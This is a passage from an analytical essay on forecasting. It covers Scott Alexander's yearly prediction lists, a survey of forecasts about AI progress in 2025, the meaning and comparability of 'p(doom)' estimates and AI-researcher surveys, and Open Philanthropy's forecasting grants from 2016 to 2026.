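These calculations assume that the predictions are independent, and many are not. Alexander's 2021 list gave a 20% chance each to MIRI, an AI-safety research institute, moving to Washington State, to New England and to "somewhere else". At most one could happen, so at least two of the three were certain to count as correct 80% predictions that a move would not happen. In 2020 he got several predictions wrong because of one mistaken belief about lockdowns. Related predictions make both very good and very bad years more common than the binomial formula implies, so a single list is even weaker evidence than it looks.

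### Easy questions, private questions and doubtful grades

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and former trader, responds to Alexander's lists each year by saying whether he would buy, sell or hold at each probability, and later reviews both sets of forecasts. In *Evaluating 2021 ACX Predictions*, Mowshowitz (2022) argues that no score can measure an author's skill when he can pick easier or harder questions. A commenter on Econlib suspected that Alexander might, without noticing, be predicting only things he already felt sure of.

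Many of the questions are also about the author's own life. On the 2021 list, 76 of the 108 items concern Alexander's friends, household, work, habits, blog or the local rationalist community, and he kept 13 of them redacted when he published the grades. Readers can't check those or easily judge what probability would have been reasonable. He could also make some of the predictions come true himself. In 2020 he gave a 70% chance to posting that year's scores before 1 February 2021, and then posted them in April. Personal items do test the kind of judgment people need in their own decisions, and Alexander concluded from the 2020 list that he overestimates how long his friends' relationships will last. But doing well on them isn't evidence that he can forecast elections or wars.

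Alexander also scores his own predictions, and every year he throws out some because he can't decide whether they came true. In 2021 he ruled that Google did "widely" allow remote work with "no questions asked", which he had given a 20% chance. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten disagreed, and under Mowshowitz's review a manager at Google explained that the policy lasted only as long as the pandemic, after which staff had to apply. Others thought Alexander's ruling was right, because the question was about what Google allowed on the day. Mowshowitz ended up calling it undecidable. He said the same about Alexander's 40% prediction that a new variant would leave no existing vaccine more than 50% effective. Alexander counted it as true because of Omicron, but a booster brought protection back above 50%.

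Alexander graded both of these questions against himself. If he had decided the Google question the other way, his 80% bin would have gone from 20 out of 23 to 21 out of 23, and without the vaccine question his 60% bin would have been 11 out of 21. So there is no sign that he was lenient, and the stakes were small. But an author with something to sell could shift a bin of twenty predictions just as far in his own favour by grading one or two questions leniently.

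Even with fair questions and an honest grader, a calibration graph wouldn't measure resolution. If a forecaster gives 75% to each of ten certainties and ten coin flips, on average 15 of the 20 come true, and the graph is perfect. A second forecaster who gives 100% to the certainties and 50% to the flips is just as well calibrated and much more useful. Alexander's bins can't distinguish the two, but the Brier score can, averaging 0.375 for the first and 0.25 for the second on the scale from 0 to 2. His own record may show a little of this problem, because his 70% and 80% predictions came true almost equally often over the three years.

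Mowshowitz's review shows that calibration can also miss tension between forecasts. He had given a 60% chance to a new COVID variant making up more than a quarter of cases by the end of 2021, and a 70% chance to the United States averaging fewer than 10,000 cases a day that December. He noticed the tension only when he went back over his reasoning, and he called his COVID forecasts a correlated disaster.

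### Who else does it, and why

Bryan Caplan praised Alexander's lists on Econlib in April 2017, writing that "this intensity of scrupulous rationality does approach the divine". One of his readers said he had made a similar list for 2016 and found he was overconfident. Another said she would pay attention when somebody ran a controlled study with more than one person.

Other writers graded themselves without giving probabilities. In *2014 Predictions Review*, Farley (2015) went over his forecasts on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, which covered the World Series, North Korean nuclear tests and the number of days Bashar al-Assad would stay in power. Journalists at Quartz (2016) gave themselves 3.5 out of 6 for their geopolitical forecasts that year, after 5 out of 6 the year before. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts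 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Without probabilities, readers can't tell whether 48% is good, because that depends on how likely the forecasts were to come true. The grades also depend on how the writers interpret their own wording. For example, the State of AI Report forecast that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. It counts this as a hit because the model Kimi K3 came first on a leaderboard for web development, but adds that this was not overall supremacy.

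The best defence of these lists is that the usual alternative, vague commentary, is worse. Quartz's journalists complained that most commentators had misread 2016 and that few had admitted it. In the spring of 2021 a columnist could have written that Andrew Yang "looked strong" in the race for mayor of New York, and nobody could have called that wrong later. Alexander wrote 80%, and then had to mark it as a miss in front of his readers. Once some writers do this, their vaguer rivals look somewhat worse by comparison. But scoring is voluntary, and a pundit who never publishes a list has no misses to explain. Twenty predictions are too few to prove calibration, but even a list that short commits its author to claims that can turn out to be false.

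The defence is weaker for longer-range forecasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *Grading My 2018 Predictions For 2023* (2023), Alexander writes that looking five years ahead had felt fifty times harder than looking one year ahead, and that he had partly given up on clear, gradable probabilities and made "total guesses". In Bayesian Investor's *5 Year Predictions* (2023), the blogger graded himself against Alexander over the same period and thought he had done slightly worse.

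### From lists to contests

Comparing forecasters on the same questions removes much of the author's control. Readers began doing this with Alexander's own lists. In *Scott Alexander 2021 predictions* (2021), one reader took a copy with the percentages removed, filled in her own, and then recorded how far she moved after seeing other people's. She gave a 73% chance to a prediction about Biden's approval rating that turned out to be wrong, and raised it to 75% after seeing Alexander's 80%.

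A LessWrong user, Simon M, scored Alexander, Mowshowitz and several prediction markets on the 2021 questions. Mowshowitz beat Alexander, and the markets beat both. Alexander took this calmly and said the comparison was a little unfair to him because Mowshowitz had seen his numbers first and traders in the markets could have read both sets of forecasts. The comparison still shows that readers could have got better forecasts elsewhere, which his calibration graph doesn't show.

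For 2022 Alexander ran a contest in which everybody gave probabilities for the same events, so nobody could do well just by picking easy questions. The contest resembled IARPA's, with common questions, a deadline and a scoring rule, and the results included a comparison with the median superforecaster. Some entrants had trouble interpreting their scores. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one was surprised to find himself level with the median superforecaster. Another had a score of 36.96 and couldn't work out why that put him in the 68th percentile when the table gave a median of 34.63. A third asked Alexander to bring back the calibration graphs because she couldn't interpret numbers based on the log score.

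Contests also give entrants a new incentive to exaggerate. The log score is proper, like the Brier score, but an entrant who wants to come first in a large field has to beat everyone else, and the winner will usually be someone who was bold and lucky. A single year's winner may be a fine forecaster, but it takes a second year of results to find out, as it did with GJP's superforecasters.

### The yearly survey of AI forecasts

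AI Digest, a website about AI progress, applied the same idea to AI in a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It kept 421 respondents after filtering the data, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). They forecast five benchmark scores, four ratings of dangerous capabilities, AI companies' revenue and public concern. Everyone had the same questions and the organisers settled the answers, so respondents could not choose easy questions or grade themselves.

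They were not a cross-section of anybody. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter. Nearly three quarters claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, most of them five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that the result would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. The research group Epoch AI, working with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, compared their median forecasts with what happened by the end of 2025 in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*:

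| Question | Level at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
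| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Respondents did well on the benchmarks. They expected very large jumps in a single year, and large jumps occurred. Their precision was partly luck, though. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, and the best reported FrontierMath score rose from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast before the announcement was around 30% below the final result, and the median afterwards was around 10% too high. The near-perfect 40% comes from combining the two sets of forecasts.

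Respondents did worse outside the benchmarks. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey started from an outdated figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the three companies' revenue rate at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to triple at most, which would have brought it to only $19.2 billion even from that higher starting point, but it grew about 4.8 times. Respondents also expected the public to become far more worried than it did.

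The ratings of dangerous capabilities came from OpenAI's own scale. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question could not be scored. The average Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.515, slightly worse than answering 50% each time would have scored. Three questions are too few to prove much, and the outcome depended on how OpenAI chose to rate its own models as well as on what they could do.

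The number of respondents can make the evidence look stronger than it is. People could add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The answer fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench, and 58% for revenue. But the 111 people who gave a revenue range were all forecasting the same number. If it had come out at $18 billion, most of them would have looked well calibrated. The survey had hundreds of forecasters but only eleven questions. Ten of these could be settled, and several of those depended on how fast the same few models improved.

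Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third. She writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, which she calls the reverse of the conventional wisdom. The AI Futures Project and AI Digest launched a second survey with *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which again asks about benchmarks, revenue and public opinion.

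People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but the two groups did not differ measurably in accuracy. On the five benchmarks, the short-timeline group averaged −0.014 and the later group +0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. Epoch AI's statistical test gives p = 0.39, so chance alone would often produce a gap that large. The comparison is also narrow, because most of the later group still expected such machines in the 2030s, and hardly anyone who thinks they are many decades away took part.

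Even a clear win for either group would have settled little about AI timelines. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who argues that human-level AI is decades off. People like Lifland and Erdil can expect the same benchmark scores next year but disagree about how much those scores indicate about AI's ability to replace human workers.

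## Epistemic-status notes, stated credences and p(doom)

Alexander's yearly predictions had a date on which he could mark them right or wrong. Rationalists and effective altruists also often say how sure they are about claims that have no such date. Essayists put a note about their confidence at the top of a post, people attach a percentage to a claim in passing, and since 2023 journalists have asked executives and officials for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. None of these habits started with GJP, though people who like stating percentages have since cited its results to defend the practice.

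### Where the three habits came from

Rationalists call the note at the top of a post its "epistemic status". The EA Forum explainer *Epistemic status* uses an Urban Dictionary definition, in which the note covers how confident the author is, how much reputation they would stake on the post and what tests its thesis has passed.

Epistemic-status notes seem to have begun as a way to label old essays on a personal website. In *Epistemic State*, muflax explained that old essays deserved to stay online after their author had changed his mind, but that readers might mistake an unlabelled one for a current opinion. The essayist Gwern copied the idea, using a fixed list of words adapted from those US intelligence analysts use to express probability. The link to intelligence work is therefore through the analysts' vocabulary, not through GJP. Friedman and colleagues' rounding results suggest that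 a blogger with no track record loses very little by writing "likely" instead of "72%".

Alexander dropped the fixed list and wrote his notes in free text, and most people copied him. Free-text notes are harder to use. Isaac King's post against the term p(doom), for example, opens with "Complete speculation, somewhat informed by copious arguing about the subject on Twitter." In *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing*, a blogger admits to having started the notes as a "hack" for publishing half-baked ideas, and finds it funny that readers praise them. The blogger still thinks the practice is honest, and I agree that it helps to know an essay took an afternoon. But "complete speculation" can never turn out to be wrong, so readers couldn't check a writer's record even from a hundred such notes.

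People were putting percentages on claims before GJP too, as LessWrong's prediction thread for 2010 shows. The tournament only supplied evidence for the practice afterwards.

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a 2009 LessWrong comment by the programmer Tim Tyler. The term is written like a formula from probability theory, and for more than a decade it remained shorthand among rationalists and AI researchers, most of whom knew the arguments behind it.

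### From shorthand to interview question

The phrase "p(doom)" reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. That year Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told the podcaster Logan Bartlett that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation might be 10 to 25%. In November the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her p(doom), and she said about 15%. At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25%.

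In September 2026, p(doom) became headline news. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems with human values at the same company, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) soon explained p(doom) to readers of the news site Axios. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% within a decade didn't seem unreasonable. He also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

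Other figures came from interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with current and former employees of the large AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, quotes Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, a risk he called absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented, so the interviews don't show what a typical employee thinks.

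Some people who had previously given numbers now described the risk in words. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported, without a percentage, that the AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano had warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

### Why two people's numbers may not be comparable

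Christiano had earlier given widely differing estimates for three outcomes, any of which could be called his p(doom). In a LessWrong post of April 2023, he gave a 22% chance that AI takes over, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of someone building powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years.

News reports make the problem worse. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites Hinton's 10%, says that not all estimates are that alarming, and then cites a study in which experts also gave 10%. That study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked 272 experts about harms such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. The experts gave at least a 10% chance to harm on that scale from 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. Hinton was estimating the chance that everyone dies,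 whereas the harm in the study could be purely financial.

The period an estimate covers matters nearly as much. The *Los Angeles Times* article gives the period for Hubinger's estimate as "within the next decade" in its text but "this decade" in the summary at the top. The first runs to 2036, and the second ends about three years after he wrote. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about a 3.4% chance by the end of 2029. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King (2024) lists versions covering the next 5 to 10 years and the next 80 to 200, and notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means any time at all.

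Some people give the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that someone builds human-level or superhuman AI, while others include the chance that nobody does. Suppose two people both say 10%, and both think there is a 50% chance that anyone builds such a system this century. One means the overall chance of catastrophe, so she thinks the chance is 20% if the system is built. The other means the chance of catastrophe if the system is built, so his overall figure is 5%.

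The least visible assumption in a p(doom) is how people will respond to the risk. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance of catastrophe if nobody regulates or slows AI down. If she thinks such action is 50% likely and would cut the risk to 10%, her unconditional figure is 40%. Most people who state a p(doom) don't say whether it is conditional or unconditional. A reader may take the 40% as a fixed fact about AI, when a large part of it is a guess about what governments and companies will do.

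### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, the group for which Kokotajlo reviewed GJP's findings, asked AI researchers questions like these in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, and her colleagues invite everyone they can reach who has recently published at the main AI conferences, and they pay people to answer. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, about 17% of those invited, and the 2023 survey had 2,778, or 15%.

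In both years Grace's team randomly assigned researchers differently worded questions about extinction. In the general version, researchers estimated how likely "future AI advances" were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A third, new in 2023, added "within the next 100 years" to the end of the general version. Everyone also estimated how likely the long-run results were to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The results below come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) and AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

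| Question | Median, 2022 (answers) | Median, 2023 (answers) | Gave at least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 5% (149) | 5% (1,321) | 47% |
| Inability to control AI | 10% (162) | 10% (661) | 51% |
| Within 100 years | not asked | 5% (655) | 41% |
| Extremely bad outcome, if such machines exist | 5% (559) | 5% (2,704) | 38% |

The probability in the second row should not be higher than the one in the first, because losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Each person saw only one version, so no one contradicted themselves, but the group's median probability for the narrower event was twice that for the broader one. Perhaps mentioning loss of control brought a concrete scenario to mind.

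The difference is smaller than the medians suggest, though. Researchers mostly answer in round numbers, and almost nobody gave a figure between 5% and 10%, so the median is 5% when 47% of people say 10% or more, and 10% when 51% do. With samples of this size, a gap of four percentage points would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. The same pattern appeared in 2022, which makes it more likely that the wording had an effect, but that effect is much smaller than a doubling of researchers' concern.

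The same caution applies to the latest edition, whose results came out in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses in December 2024, got 2,052 replies (10%), and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question was 10%, up from 5% the year before, but the mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across the three extinction questions combined, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, compared with about 47% in 2023. A headline saying that researchers' fears had doubled would therefore rest on a rise of about four percentage points in the share giving at least 10%.

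AI Impacts has good replies to the worry that people who fear AI were more likely to answer its 2023 survey. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and researchers who had barely thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. These replies don't rule out every bias. Portfolio reports that Grace's team thinks the 2024 sample underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences used to find respondents.

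It is less clear what the respondents had in mind. AI Impacts grants that "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" makes the event broader than extinction, and that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the number. Portfolio also mentions a survey of over 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question. Both results can be right, since someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation.

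The wording had a far larger effect on dates. In 2023 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do every *occupation* by 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should be close together. The gap was still 56 years in the 2024 edition, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know why it exists. They also found that people asked for the year by which they would give even odds named one 17 years away on average, while the answers of people asked for probabilities by fixed years implied a date 34 years away. Anyone's p(doom) for the next ten or thirty years depends on when they expect machines to reach such abilities.

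Small probabilities may be especially sensitive to wording. AI Impacts discusses an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". They gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than people who answered in the usual way. Grace thinks this doesn't undermine her results. She argues that someone who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to type a whole number wouldn't type 5, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures. Her argument is a reasonable defence of the view that the researchers' concern is real, but it doesn't establish whether 5% is a better estimate than 0.5%.

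Other groups have since answered versions of the general question. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event gave a median in the 40–60% range before the event began. The audience was self-selected and chose from a list of ranges, and the question added the condition that AI development continue "unimpeded". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports asking 241 language models from 33 developers the original question. Their median was 10.0%, the same as the researchers' latest figure. This is hardly independent confirmation, since the models presumably learned from text that often repeats that figure and similar ones.

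Researchers' views on what to do also depend on the question. In the 2024 edition of AI Impacts' survey, 34% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% said faster and 29% chose the current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Opinion may have shifted between the surveys, but asking which pace makes people most optimistic is also different from asking whether they want development slowed or stopped.

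### What the number is good for

Defenders of p(doom) argue that numbers reveal disagreements hidden by words. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* points out that "I'm optimistic" may mean a risk below 1% to one person and below 20% to another. Numbers also show how far somebody has moved. If a researcher said 5% in 2023 and says 20% now, readers can ask her what changed, which they couldn't easily do if she had said she was "concerned" both times. A commenter under *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* thinks that knowing what mainstream experts believe is somewhat useful for predicting how the rest of society will react, but that many of those experts pay little attention to the arguments.

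King accepts the case for numerical probabilities but wants people to stop using p(doom), which he thinks has become a badge of group membership. In a footnote to *Stop talking about p(doom)*, he recalls a joke on Twitter that anyone whose figure is too low can now lose access to "the EA cuddle pile". He recommends specifying exactly which future events the probability covers when talking to people who understand probability, and using ordinary language with everyone else.

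Another complaint is that the number can hide the lack of a model. Most people who state a p(doom) can't show the calculation behind it, as a weather forecaster can, although a few, such as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, have multiplied out a chain of estimates that others can dispute one at a time. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, so that people can "prove or disprove them". People also disagree about how much authority such figures deserve and whether governments should act on them.

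"I'm worried about AI" is vaguer than "my p(doom) is 20%" and no more falsifiable, but people are less likely to mistake it for a measurement. I think the numbers are useful for finding large disagreements, such as between 1% and 50%, provided both people mean the same event. The surveys give little reason to care about the difference between 5% and 10%.

GJP's forecasts were easier to check than p(doom) estimates. When IARPA asked whether Moody's would downgrade Greek debt by a certain day, every forecaster answered the same question and got a score once that day came. Hubinger's estimate can be roughly restated as an answer to a similar question, whether AI will have killed everyone by September 2036. But forecasts on that question could be scored only if the answer turned out to be no, because otherwise nobody would be alive to score them. Bets have the same problem, since a person who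 bets on extinction can't collect.

Even humanity's survival would be very weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose a reader in 2026 thinks Hubinger's 10% and a sceptic's 1% are equally likely to be the right probability that humanity won't survive the decade. The chance of survival is 90% if Hubinger is right and 99% if the sceptic is. If humanity does survive to 2036, the reader should be 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90), or about 52%, confident in the sceptic's figure, up from 50%.

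The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock co-founded, tries to address the difficulty of scoring p(doom) estimates by asking experts, experienced forecasters and the public specific, measurable questions about AI and tracking their accuracy, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article. In the spring of 2026 it also asked them about a catastrophe in which AI kills at least 10% of the world's population. A good record on the nearer-term questions would be evidence of a forecaster's skill, but her estimate for the catastrophe would still be unscored.

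## Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants, 2016 to 2026

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder linked to effective altruism, gave millions of dollars towards FRI's surveys. Over ten years it funded Tetlock's research, then forecasting platforms and FRI, and finally a forecasting programme with its own staff, which it closed in March 2026. By then it had changed its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

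### The first grant

Open Philanthropy grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose staff were talking to Tetlock while the tournament was running. In February 2014 Alexander Berger, then a GiveWell analyst and now Coefficient Giving's chief executive, asked him how donors could help forecasting (GiveWell, *A conversation with Philip Tetlock on February 12, 2014*, 2014). In December 2015 Tetlock used Twitter to gauge interest in a project he called the Alpha Pundit Challenge. Open Philanthropy contacted him to ask how he was paying for it, and in March 2016 gave him $500,000.

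The Alpha Pundit Challenge would turn pundits' vague predictions into numbers. Tetlock's favourite kind of target was a claim like Dick Cheney's that the nuclear deal with Iran "will lead to a nuclear-armed Iran". Cheney gave no date, so nobody could ever show that he was wrong. A second project would ask experts on both sides of a polarised issue, such as Barack Obama's health-care law, to write forecasting questions about it and answer them. Tetlock thought that pundits who had to give numbers would be held accountable for their mistakes, and would have more reason to listen to opponents who might know something.

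Open Philanthropy's staff called the grant speculative in *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting*. Forecasting fitted none of their focus areas, so they considered the grant a one-off. They argued that the work was important, neglected and tractable, the three tests effective altruists usually apply to a cause, but they described the money mainly as "open-ended support of someone we believe has done impressive work in the past". Their doubts were that Tetlock had little time for the projects, that nobody involved had much experience of running a large public-facing one, and that he had already raised $200,000 elsewhere, so their money might only replace someone else's. They hoped to help bring about a world in which people routinely compare policy claims with the best available forecasts, but thought this grant very unlikely to do so directly. Their example of a moderate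 success was Nate Silver's effect on how people analyse presidential elections.

The staff relied on GJP's findings for their view of Tetlock, citing the gains from training and teamwork. They also wrote, citing Tetlock's book, that GJP had easily outperformed intelligence analysts with access to classified data, and attributed the 30% figure to "one news article". Leech and Yagudin did not dispute that figure until 2022. The mistake probably made little difference to the grant, since Tetlock's record would have justified $500,000 without it.

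On 8 March, Open Philanthropy and Tetlock discussed how Open Philanthropy's staff could become better forecasters (Open Philanthropy, 2016). One idea was to list events that people would expect if AI were advancing fast enough to disrupt labour markets, such as driverless Ubers by the end of 2017.

### From one professor to a field

The second grant was three times as large. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy gave the University of Pennsylvania $1,550,000 for a project called "Making Conversations Smarter, Faster", according to *UPenn — Philip Tetlock’s Forecasting Project* by Good Ventures, the foundation that has supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. Tetlock, Mellers and Daniel Kahneman planned to build a system that would reward people for the quality of their contributions to a policy debate or a forecasting exercise. They hoped to find "super analysts", people unusually good at telling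 strong arguments from weak ones, as the tournament had found superforecasters. Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock’s “Making Conversations Smarter, Faster” Forecasting Project* (2017) mentions a further $250,000 in February 2019, though it isn't clear whether the $1.55 million includes it.

Other grants funded forecasting on questions less like those GJP had scored. One paid Tetlock's team $275,000 to plan a large tournament on "distant and sometimes hard-to-define events", according to Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania Forecasting Tournament Planning*. Open Philanthropy also paid Hypermind, a forecasting company, $121,124 to work with the forecasting website Metaculus on a tournament about AI hardware, benchmarks, research trends and investment. It listed that contract under risks from advanced AI, according to the grant text reproduced in Longterm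 Wiki's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament*. During the pandemic, Open Philanthropy paid the company Good Judgment to publish forecasts about COVID.

Open Philanthropy also supported Metaculus directly, and it funded INFER, another forecasting platform, through ARLIS, an intelligence-research laboratory at the University of Maryland. FRI, Tetlock's institute, received its first grant in December 2022. In February 2025 it received two more, totaling $10,080,000 over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*. That is twenty times the size of Tetlock's first grant. In 2016 Tetlock had wanted to make pundits accountable. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* says the 2025 money was for research on how to forecast existential risks, estimates of those risks, and work on early warning signs.

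### The theory behind the programme

Until 2023, the team that made Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants also handled forecasting. Its leader, Luke Muehlhauser, had investigated the 2017 grant. In August 2023 Open Philanthropy hired Benjamin Tereick, who had worked on forecasts of existential risk at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. By January 2024 he had one full-time colleague. On 19 February, Tereick (2024) announced in *New Grantmaking Program* that forecasting was now a focus area, with the aim to "help realize the promise of forecasting as a way to improve high-stakes decisions". He said his team did not yet know which type of project was most promising.

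Open Philanthropy reasoned roughly that politicians, officials and managers make decisions affecting millions of people on the basis of vague judgments about the future, so when a disaster comes, nobody can work out whether they should have foreseen it. If they used probabilities and kept score, people could see what they had predicted and whom to trust next time. Tetlock had shown that choosing good forecasters, training them and combining their forecasts improves accuracy, including in what Open Philanthropy called "high-stakes situations", such as national elections and geopolitical crises. It expected that if forecasts like these reached the people in charge, their decisions would improve.

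GJP's results support the claim about accuracy, at least for short-range questions. They don't bear on the last step, because IARPA scored forecasts but didn't examine how anyone used them. "High-stakes" also covered both elections, the kind of event GJP had scored, and catastrophes caused by AI, which were a growing concern for the programme.

Two versions of *Forecasting*, the web page on which Open Philanthropy explained the programme, show the change. The earlier version dates from soon after the launch, and the later one was online in November 2025.

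| | Early version | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Support people and organisations in the forecasting community | Produce good forecasts on high-stakes questions and get them to decision-makers |
| Examples of disasters | Wars, pandemics, terrorism | Wars, pandemics, failures of critical infrastructure |
| Emphasis | None on any one subject | Existential and global catastrophic risks, with AI and biotechnology as examples |
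| Platforms and tools named | Metaculus, Hypermind, INFER | Metaculus, Mantic, Sage |
| Grants so far | 22, over $26 million | 31, over $44 million |

Both versions cite Tetlock in the same words. The early version presents a healthy community of forecasters as the way to better decisions. The later version's statement of aims no longer mentions that community, and the funder wants tools "that use AI to make better and/or cheaper predictions".

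Some of the pressure for this change came from effective altruists. Several commenters on the EA Forum announcement doubted that forecasting deserved charitable money at all. One suspected that it appealed to effective altruists because they like games. Another asked who read INFER's reports. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, thought the platforms Open Philanthropy had funded had little publicly visible impact per dollar, and he put AI tools for forecasting at the top of his list of things to fund instead. One critic guessed that the money had overwhelmingly gone to community sites such as Manifold and Metaculus.

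Tereick replied that Open Philanthropy had never funded Manifold, that one of its largest forecasting grants had gone to FRI, and that forecasting took only about 1% of its spending. He confirmed that the funder also wanted forecasts for its own decisions. He agreed that this kind of forecasting had been less successful than people might have expected ten years earlier, but noted that forecasting from models is already a large industry in finance, marketing and sport. He suggested that forecasting by human judgment might be a harder problem, which no single organisation has enough reason to pay to solve because others could copy the solution for free. This is a reasonable argument for philanthropic funding, but it could also excuse almost any amount of failure in the meantime. Tereick imagined looking back on the programme in five to ten years, but it lasted only a little over two.

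### The last call for proposals

The programme's final call, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, moved much further towards AI. The forecasting team offered $8–10 million for AI systems that forecast and for AI that helps people reason soundly. It expected most grants to be between $100,000 and $1 million and to last six months to two years. Applicants could propose programs that answer forecasting questions, build models, explain the reasoning behind a forecast, or break a vague question into scorable parts.

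The team had also become stricter about what makes a forecast useful, asking whether people could act on it as well as whether it was accurate. If a candidate's chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%, most people have no reason to do anything differently. A forecast of emissions under a particular carbon tax is more useful because it predicts the result of a choice. The team also wrote that a record of accuracy is often not enough to convince decision-makers, who want to see the reasoning. This was a large concession to experience, because GJP had relied entirely on track records to decide whom to trust.

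The team expected AI forecasters to match or beat the best superforecasters soon. That would weaken the case for funding large groups of human forecasters and strengthen the case for building the software and connecting it to institutions. The team had also considered whether such projects might speed up AI development in general, but judged that they would do more good than harm, partly because the sums were small.

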